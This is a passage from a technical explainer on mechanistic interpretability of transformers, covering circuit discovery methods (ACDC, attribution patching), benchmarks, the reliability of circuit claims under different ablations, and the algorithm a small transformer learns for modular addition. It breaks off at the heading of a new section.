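The circuit includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but most of these heads matter at only one position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit includes 1.1% of all combinations of head and position. The heads also fit their types less neatly than the table suggests. One duplicate-token head and two induction heads only weakly show the attention pattern expected of their type, and the backup heads behave in several different ways.

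### What the circuit leaves unexplained

Wang and colleagues did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads' output comes to encode position. They guessed that the negative name movers might make the model less confident, which would limit the penalty in training when it is wrong.

The largest gap is the MLP layers. All 26 parts of the circuit are attention heads, and the main experiments left the MLP layers running. In a separate check, Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers one at a time. Removing the first reversed the model's preference, but removing any other single layer did little. Removing all the later layers together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, and the model could no longer do the task. The later layers therefore matter as a group, which experiments on single layers would not have revealed. The circuit explains how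 information about the names moves through the sentence, but not what the MLP layers do to that information.

### Pruning connections automatically

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It treats the model as a graph in which each head or MLP layer is a node. An edge joins two nodes when one can read the other's output from the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. ACDC tests them in order, from the output back towards the input:

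1. Take an edge and replace the information that passes along it with the information from the altered prompt.
2. Measure how far the model's predictions now are from those of the complete model.
3. Delete the edge permanently if the distance has grown by less than a chosen threshold, and otherwise restore it.
4. Go on to the next edge, leaving the deleted ones out.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

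Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on tasks for which people had already found circuits by hand. One task was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which were in the circuit found by hand, and it recovered all five types of component. On the indirect-object task, it usually missed the negative name movers, because these heads reduce performance and the search is designed to preserve it. ACDC found them only with a very low threshold.

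ACDC's results also depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers built to run a known program, it did poorly when it replaced activations with ones from altered prompts, but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. In another case, the order in which it tested the edges changed the result. Nobody knows the right settings in advance for a behaviour that is not yet understood, so an ACDC circuit is best treated as a hypothesis to test with further experiments. ACDC also returns only a list of connections, so a researcher still has to work out what the components do, such as that a certain attention head moves names.

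### Estimating the effect from gradients

ACDC runs the model at least once for every edge. That is practical for GPT-2 small but not for a detailed search of a large model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, which has 2.7 billion neuron activations on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Exact patching needs a separate run for each activation.

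Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with an estimate:

effect ≈ gradient × (altered activation − original activation)

The gradient is the rate at which the measure changes as the activation changes. If it is 0.5 and the activation goes from 4 to 1, the estimated effect is 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. If the activation is a list of numbers, the researcher multiplies each entry's gradient by its change and adds up the results. Backpropagation, the procedure also used in training, computes the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Two forward passes, on the original and altered prompts, give the changes in the activations. The method therefore needs only three passes to estimate the effect of every part of the model, however many parts there are.

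The estimate assumes that the measure changes at a constant rate from the original activation to the altered one. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which the estimate is badly wrong and makes an important part look unimportant.

Attribution patching can greatly underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and its match score for the first is 6 higher than for the second. The first position's share of the attention is then 0.998, and a slightly different score would hardly change it, so the gradient is close to zero (0.0025). If the altered prompt changes the difference in scores from 6 to −6, the share falls to 0.002, a drop of almost 1. Attribution patching multiplies the gradient by the 12-point change in the difference, so it estimates a drop of only 0.03.

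In the other situation, two effects nearly cancel. For example, a head might raise the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lower it by 0.9 through later layers, for a total of 0.1. If the estimate of the second effect is 10% too large, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

Kramár and colleagues corrected the first problem by calculating the change in attention exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. They reduced the second by repeating the estimate with the gradient through one layer at a time set to zero, then averaging the sizes of the results. They recommend using even the improved version only as a filter, and checking the highest-scoring parts with exact patching. This removes false alarms, but a part wrongly ranked low may never be checked. They therefore also patched random groups of the remaining parts to estimate how large any missed effect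 could be.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that corrections near the patched part miss the main source of error. Most of it comes from the way the rest of the network bends the effect. If δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure, which describes this bending, then

true effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Attribution patching keeps only the first-order term. Computing the second-order term takes about one more backward pass, and comparing the sizes of the two terms helps identify when the estimate is unreliable. In the models that Zhang and Wang tested, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual neuron, with almost no correlation between them. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse. A version of their correction that divides the change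 into five smaller steps cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta.

An older remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two runs. In the example of saturated attention, five evenly spaced points give an estimate of 0.98, very close to the true change. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) applied this idea to edges and found that five points were enough to find good circuits. With five points, the method takes five times as long as plain attribution patching.

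A search can find good circuits even when its estimates of individual effects are inaccurate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and exact effects for the edges of a small model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact values and were about twice as large on average. Yet when Syed and colleagues kept the highest-scoring edges, the result matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC's did on two tasks out of three. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* similarly reports good circuits from scores that approximate patching poorly. A search only has to separate the edges that matter from those that don't, so even large errors do no harm if they leave each edge in the right group. Measuring how much one head contributes still requires the exact experiment.

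### How current methods compare

Agreement with hand-made circuits is a weak test because the people who made them may have missed edges or included irrelevant ones. Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare methods by what their circuits do. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B.

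Each method ranks the edges of a model. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes from the top of the ranking, from 0.1% of the edges up to all of them. To measure a circuit's faithfulness, it replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered prompt. Faithfulness has the same form as the patching effect above, and a value of 1 means that the circuit gives the same logit difference as the whole model. One of the benchmark's two scores is the average gap between faithfulness and 1 over all sizes, so lower is better.

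The table gives this score for some of the methods. The last two rows come from a 2025 competition on the same benchmark, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. A dash means there is no score.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
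|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of edges | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Attribution patching of whole parts | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of edges | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Filtering of unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | – |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |

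The best method on average in Mueller and colleagues' tests was edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, in the version that computes gradients at points between the two inputs. Plain attribution patching was close behind and did slightly better on the harder science questions. Methods that rank whole heads and MLP layers did badly, because including a head or layer also includes all its outgoing edges.

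Exact patching did poorly on Qwen, even though it is the method that the others try to approximate. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is so slow. It also tests each edge alone, and removing many edges together can have quite a different effect. Exact patching did even worse on a model that they had trained to contain a known circuit, where it ranked a true circuit edge above a false one only 28% of the time. Random ranking should do so about half the time, and the best method did so 81% of the time.

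The competition brought modest improvements. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that an edge can seem to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. They recalculated the scores on many resamples and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. This gave some of the lowest (best) scores on the benchmark, though on multiple choice in Llama their entry scored 0.45, against 0.14 for the integrated-gradients baseline.

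Another team averaged the rankings of four methods and did best on the benchmark's other score, which rewards a circuit for performing well rather than for matching the model. A circuit can exceed 1 on that score by leaving out parts that make the right answer less likely, such as the negative name movers. Researchers can use this score to study what produces a correct answer, and the score in the table to study everything the model does on the task.

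The benchmark barely measures how well a method finds very small circuits, the kind a person could hope to understand. It weights each range of sizes by its width, so circuits with fewer than 1% of the edges (about 320 edges in GPT-2 small) make up only 1% of the score. A method could fail completely at those sizes and lose about 0.01, which is as large as many of the differences between the leading methods.

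The ranking also depends on how the benchmark disables, or ablates, the rest of the model. *CircuitKIT* warns that changing the type of ablation can reverse the order of the methods. MIB always ablates with activations from altered prompts, and methods that search with the same kind of activation did better than those that search with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the search resembles the test.

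### How hard the search is in principle

None of these methods guarantees the smallest circuit. Trying every combination of parts would, but even the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked whether an algorithm could avoid such a search. They studied networks made only of MLP layers and treated each neuron as a part.

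One of their problems is to take a network, an input and a number u, and find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on that input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. An algorithm that did so for one NP-complete problem could be adapted to solve all the others in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

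Requiring the circuit to match the network on every possible input makes the problem even harder, because just checking a proposed circuit then involves a search over inputs. Adolfi and colleagues connect this with circuits that look faithful on a test set and fail elsewhere. Finding a small set of neurons to patch is also NP-hard, as is finding a small set that every sufficient circuit must draw on. Accepting an approximate answer does not make these problems easier under any of the standard definitions of approximation that they considered, and they did not find that restricting the search to shallow networks helped.

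Some useful questions are easier to answer. An efficient algorithm can find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be indispensable to it. Removing neurons one by one from the whole network will find such a circuit. The output is right at the start and wrong once no neurons are left, so at least one removal must change it from right to wrong. The neurons present just before that removal form the circuit, and the neuron removed is indispensable. The circuit may still contain many other neurons that do nothing for the task.

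Adolfi and colleagues think ACDC works as well as it does because it solves this easier kind of problem. It removes one edge at a time, with one test per edge, so the number of tests grows manageably with the number of edges. (This growth is polynomial, although Syed and colleagues describe it as exponential.) The drawback is that its circuits may include superfluous parts and depend on the order of removal. Similarly, when Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on the same copying task, it returned circuits with different edges that performed the task about equally well.

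On the usual assumption, these worst-case hardness results rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every network, including networks designed to be difficult. They don't show that any particular trained network is difficult, since training may produce regularities that make its circuits easier to find. Programs for another NP-complete problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, solve many large practical cases, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that some circuit problems could be translated into that form and solved with the same programs. They doubt that trained networks generally make the search this easy, because existing methods often return unfaithful and inconsistent circuits. But the methods themselves could also be causing those failures, and nobody has measured how hard the search is in real language models.

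## How a circuit claim is tested and how it can be wrong

Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small as the circuit for indirect-object identification. Such a claim implies at least three things: the heads can do the task without the rest of the model, no other parts of the model do the same job, and each of the 26 heads contributes something. They defined a measurable criterion for each. Because they ran the tests on the same kind of prompts they had used to find the circuit, passing supports the claim only for that model and that kind of prompt.

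### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when the researchers ablate everything outside C. C \ K is the circuit without a set of parts K.

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit does about as well as the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(M \ K) − F(C \ K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit, so the circuit and the model respond alike to the same damage.
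- **Minimality:** for every part v in the circuit, there is some set K of other parts for which |F(C \ K) − F(C \ (K and v))| is large. In other words, v makes a difference in at least one situation.

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although for some heads the measured change was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

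The completeness results were worse. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only a sample. The gap between the circuit and the full model was small when they removed random subsets or all the heads of one type. But it reached 3.09 when they built subsets one head at a time, choosing each head to widen the gap as much as possible. The circuit therefore omits something that matters a lot once certain heads are missing. These subsets mixed heads of several types, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the subsets had in common.

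Faithfulness alone is a weak test. Wang and colleagues tried a cruder circuit with 13 of the heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers, among others, and its gap from the model was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Removing random subsets or whole types of head showed that the cruder circuit was less complete, but when they searched for the worst subsets, they found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

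The formulas can also give wrong results. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* describes an imaginary model in which part A does the whole task and two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Removing either of these two parts ruins the answer, so each passes the minimality test, but removing both changes nothing. Under the formula, the circuit made of A and the +1 part is incomplete, and removing the +1 part makes it complete. Testing groups of parts for minimality would fix this example, but the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the circuit.

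### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which parts belong to a circuit, but not what the parts compute. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a way to test both and give the explanation a single score. Any explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable, because they represent the same thing or because they don't matter. If the explanation is right, the model should perform just as well after researchers swap them.

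Suppose a network receives three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the two answers. The third number and a further part, C, play no role. The test works backwards from the output:

1. Choose a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). According to the hypothesis, D represents "yes".
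2. Pick at random another input for which D should also represent "yes", such as (8, 0, 4), and set out to compute D for that one.
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should represent "yes" and B "no". Take A's activation from a random input whose first number is greater than 3, and B's from a random input whose second number is not.
4. Take C's activation from any input at all. When computing A, also replace the second and third numbers with random ones, since A should ignore them.
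5. Compute the output from this mixture and record the error. Repeat many times and take the average.

Redwood Research first applied this to a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. A score of 100% meant the model did as well as before, and 0% meant it did as badly as with randomly shuffled labels. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The score was 88% with added details of how the first two heads work, 84% with details of the third instead, and 72% with both. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps (this one combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run), so it has more chances to fail.

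The second test was on induction heads in a two-layer model. The usual account is that the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. This account recovered only 35% of the performance on web text selected so that induction would probably help. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens and to include some other routes for information. This is good evidence that the test is useful, because the test exposed large gaps in one of the field's best-known explanations and helped to fill them.

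A high score still doesn't prove the explanation right. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. An explanation can also score too well by leaving out parts that hurt performance, such as the negative name movers. Redwood Research suggested letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis wherever that would change the score most. In the worst case, the computation the test requires grows exponentially with the size of the explanation.

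The scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of the developers said, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95%, but thought the actual scores might be either good enough for safety work or nearly useless. According to another comment on the post, Buck Shlegeris came to regard the negative results as the main contribution, and they helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. He thinks few others adopted the method partly because "it makes your explanations look bad". A commenter replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

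Leo Gao draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar evidence. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he acknowledges that every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures, but he sees this as room for measurable progress and accepts weaker measures in the meantime. His team ablates everything outside a circuit by replacing activations with their averages over all the pretraining text. This is stricter than using averages over prompts for the task, which still carry information about the kind of sentence in the prompt, but Gao says it is weaker than full causal scrubbing. He adds that researchers have little incentive to use stricter tests, since the extra work may produce a result that looks no more impressive than earlier ones. Because tests differ in strictness, a published score such as 87% is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it.

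### When another part takes over

Ablation can make an important part look useless if another part can do its job. Niels and Iván give an example in which part A does half of a task and part B₁ does the other half. A third part, B₂, could replace B₁, but B₁ normally suppresses it. Suppose a researcher proposes A and B₁ as the circuit. Their scores imply the following:

| Parts removed | Whole model | Proposed circuit | Gap |
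|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B₁ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing B₁ from the whole model changes nothing, so a researcher who ran only that experiment would wrongly dismiss B₁. The proposed circuit is also perfectly faithful, and only the completeness test shows that it is missing something.

Wang and colleagues encountered this when they disabled all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search on the damaged model and found the eight backup name movers. Four of these closely resemble ordinary name movers, but one seems to follow the subject of the sentence and copies "John". The researchers guessed that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they didn't test this.

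This kind of self-repair is also called the hydra effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper about false findings in the field, classifies it as overdetermination, meaning that several pathways are each enough to produce the behaviour. The paper recommends more targeted interventions, which for self-repair can mean disabling several parts together and searching again, as Wang and colleagues did. This works if the researcher has a good idea of what to disable, but the large gaps that remained in the completeness test suggest that guessing by type of head is not enough.

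Whether backups belong in the circuit depends partly on its purpose. A researcher can leave them out when explaining how the model normally chooses a name, but has to include them when trying to remove that ability, because the model may otherwise keep it.

### The score depends on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six decisions behind a faithfulness score:

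- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole parts, connections or complete paths
- what values to put in their place
- whether to ablate every position in the text or only some
- whether to destroy the original information or restore it to an altered prompt
- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything else

The seven earlier studies they compared had used seven different combinations.

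Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had obtained a score of 87% by ablating whole heads at particular positions, replacing their activations with averages. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from individual altered prompts, or when heads were ablated at every position. Scores were much higher when connections were ablated instead of whole heads. Ablating connections at particular positions, which Miller and colleagues consider the closest match to what Wang and colleagues claimed, gave a median well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

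The percentage of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so averaging first gives the circuit a perfect 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores.

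The invented example also shows that a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on any prompt. In the real data, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. That seems right, since people usually want an explanation to predict what a model does with a particular input.

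A tiny transformer built to run a known program shows why there may be no single correct score. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only character positions, so its activation is the same for every text. Setting that activation to zero removes the position information and breaks the program, so by this test the connection belongs in the circuit. But replacing it with the activation from another text changes nothing, so by that test the connection can be left out.

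This explains why ACDC, the pruning algorithm, appeared to do poorly on such models. Miller and colleagues found that its developers had used one kind of ablation to search for the circuit and another to define the correct circuit. When the same kind was used for both, ACDC and two other methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

The proposed remedy is to choose an ablation that suits the question and report exactly which one was used. Setting activations to zero is appropriate if the question includes what makes the model output a name at all. Replacing them with averages over similar prompts is appropriate if the question is only how the model selects one name over another. This remedy completely removes the disagreement in the tiny transformer. In a trained model, it clarifies what a score means, but the score may still vary widely from prompt to prompt.

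### Several explanations can pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria pick out a single explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logical functions so they could check every candidate circuit. One function was XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

A network can compute XOR in more than one way, with the same outputs but different intermediate steps. It could check whether at least one input is true and then rule out the case where both are. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then accept either.

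Méloux and colleagues tried finding a circuit and then interpreting it. In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many circuits reproduced the output perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tried starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, a researcher changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checks whether the two outputs still agree. Both of the XOR algorithms they tested matched the same network perfectly, each in several places.

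These explanations conflict over which steps lead from input to output or where those steps happen. The evidence comes from tiny networks, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so the tests can rule out few explanations. A language model handles far more inputs, which might rule out more. But the result shows that a perfect score on these tests can't establish that an explanation is the only one.

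Méloux and colleagues discuss three responses. Researchers could accept several explanations as long as each helps to predict or control the model, adopt stricter criteria, or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. Accepting several explanations is reasonable if they make the same predictions wherever someone plans to use them, but it is riskier for predicting the model's behavior on untested inputs, where they may disagree. The other two responses should reduce the number of candidates, but nobody has shown that they leave only one in a large model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes working out which questions about a network have unique answers before trying to answer them.

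### Patching a direction can activate a dormant pathway

Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in the activations, because they think that a feature lies along it. If h is the activation on the original input, h′ the activation on the altered one, and v a direction of length 1, the new activation is

h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda warned that patching a subspace of a model's activations can produce an "interpretability illusion", in which the patch changes the output through a pathway that the model wasn't using.

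The problem appears even in a network with three neurons. For an input x, the first and third neurons equal x, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the first has no effect on it.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Input 1, patched along neurons 1 and 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

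In the last row, v gives equal weight to the first two neurons. The patch changes the output from 1 to −1, the same change we would see if v carried the input to the output, although only the third neuron does. This happens because the first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the patch spreads that difference to the second neuron, which is normally inactive but strongly affects the output.

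One remedy is to split the direction into a part that can have no effect through the later weights and a part that can, then patch only the second part. Here that means patching the second neuron alone, which changes nothing and shows that the original result was an illusion.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that some intuitive and desirable explanations also count as illusions under this definition, so the check can reject good explanations. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and his co-authors found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. The three-neuron example shows that the problem is possible in principle, but not how often it occurs in language models. A successful patch shows that changing the direction can control the output. To claim that the model normally uses the direction, a researcher also needs to show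 that the part of the direction that later layers read varies with the feature when nobody intervenes.

### Convincing results from random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

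*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, with random weights. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews appeared to contain information about whether each review was positive, although the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests removes these weak correlations, but it doesn't help when a result is well above chance and still no better than the same method would get from a random network.

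Circuit methods have the same weakness. The paper cites studies where exhaustive searches found many incompatible explanations for random toy networks, and where methods for matching an algorithm to a network also worked on random networks. Finding an algorithm that matches a trained network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned that algorithm during training.

The obvious control is to randomise the weights, rerun the method and compare the results. Researchers can also randomise one block of the network or use a partly trained version, depending on what they want to rule out. For probes, comparison with a random network eliminated some false findings and made others much smaller. The paper calls this comparison a low bar. It can show that a method finds structure too easily, but it can't help a researcher choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network much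 better than the random one.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) provides statistical tests for circuits, including one for whether a circuit contains unnecessary connections. Removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model. Such tests can therefore help improve a circuit as well as reject it.

### How comparison choices change the conclusion

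*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) is the most detailed recent test of such choices. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million weights to predict the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q, while others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". They knew which rules each proof required, and they randomised the names and added irrelevant premises. They trained both ordinary (dense) models and sparse ones, in which 25% to 90% of the weights had to be zero.

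Sheng and Fu tested whether a dense model and a model with 75% of its weights set to zero used the same attention heads. They took the ten highest-scoring heads in each model and divided the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one. Identical lists score 1, and two lists with eight heads in common score 0.67. They made similar comparisons for groups of connections.

| What they compared | Overlap | Random baseline |
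|---|---|---|
| Top ten heads, with ties broken by list order | 0.666 | 0.199 |
| Top ten heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
| Top ten groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Top ten heads by another score, with no ties | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The overlap in the first row is weak evidence for a shared circuit because it came mostly from how the software broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the software took tied heads in numerical order, so it tended to select the same ones in both models. Breaking the ties at random removed nearly all the overlap, although the models, circuits and scores were unchanged.

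Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two models could run the same algorithm in heads with different numbers. In one example Sheng and Fu examined closely, information followed the same broad route through both models but passed through different parts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* had already argued for looking beyond overlap, since two circuits can share many parts but differ in how well they reproduce the model.

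Repeating the extraction on a single model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 for groups of connections. In the sparse model, however, random selection from the candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77, so even this high overlap was barely better than chance. The two runs' rankings of the connections agreed much more than chance. Some broader results were also stable. For example, different extraction methods agreed on which training conditions produced larger circuits.

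Sheng and Fu also tested whether a circuit was specific to its task. They kept only the circuits for the simple rules that made up a compound proof and ablated everything else. In the dense model, this preserved 93% of the correct predictions for the compound proofs, compared with 30% for random sets of similar parts. But circuits for the wrong simple rules preserved 77%, so most of the advantage over random sets did not depend on the particular rules. The random control alone would not have revealed this. That part of the advantage may have come from parts that handle the format all the proofs share.

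Sheng and Fu then ablated the parts that appeared in the circuit for a compound proof but not in the circuits for its simple rules. In a sparse model trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy on the five kinds of compound proof fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple proofs stayed above 99%. This is good causal evidence that the extra parts help to combine rules in that model. In a sparse model trained without reinforcement learning, the same experiment had little or no effect on four of the five kinds of proof and reduced accuracy on the fifth to zero. The circuits were also large. Even the most compact type contained, on average, between 51% and 78% of the parts the search could choose from, depending on the training condition.

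Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report how they extracted the circuit, how they scored parts and broke ties, what random baseline they used, and at what level of detail they compared circuits. Reporting the tie-breaking rule would have let a reader question the figure of 0.666, but someone still had to rerun the comparison to find out it was misleading.

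## Complete explanations of very small models

Researchers have the best chance of completely explaining a network when it is small and trained on an exact mathematical task. They can run the network on every possible input, and mathematicians usually know several ways to do the task, so researchers have candidate algorithms to compare with the weights.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 50, the answer is 37. The sum wraps around as it would on a clock with 113 hours, and the network computes it by turning the numbers into angles.

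For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The table of starting vectors converts each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which fix a point on a circle at the angle wa. It does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer combine the two points into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using the trigonometric identities below. A sum that passes 113 goes round the circle and starts again, so the remainder needs no extra step.
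3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)). This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer.

The identities for step 2 are

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network runs this procedure at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer 8 too large scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112, one short of a multiple of 113. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer about 1.4.

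The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The weights that turn neuron activations into logits consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along each of these directions, the predicted formula explains 93% to 98% of the variation in the MLP layer's activations. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues also tested the account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly increased the loss, the error that training minimises. The loss fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five frequencies. When they deleted the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than random guessing.

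The explanation is still an approximation. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with that sum slightly improves the network's performance. The formula therefore describes what makes the network accurate and leaves out variation that does a little harm.

### What the circuit revealed about sudden generalisation

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Accuracy alone makes it look as if the network learns the rule all at once.

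Because they knew the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how much of it was present at each point. They calculated the loss with only the five frequencies left in, and separately the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies taken out. Training fell into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to pass 1,400).** The network learns the training pairs without using the five frequencies.
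- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** It comes to depend on the five frequencies even for the training pairs, while accuracy on new pairs stays low.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** The memorised answers fade and accuracy on new pairs jumps.

The circuit had therefore formed well before the jump. The likely cause is weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The circuit does the task with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure did not grok.

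This is a good example of internal evidence explaining what test scores could not. But the two measures require knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

The same method can also fail because the researcher describes the weights in the wrong terms. Similar networks learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and earlier studies found every frequency in their weights, which suggested a different and less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the network reduces multiplication to addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. Since 2 is the second power and 6 is the third, their product is the fifth power, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. If researchers order the numbers by exponent instead of size, they find only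 a few frequencies in the weights. Mathematicians have known this ordering for centuries, but researchers have no comparable guide to the inside of a language model.

### Two explanations of the same network

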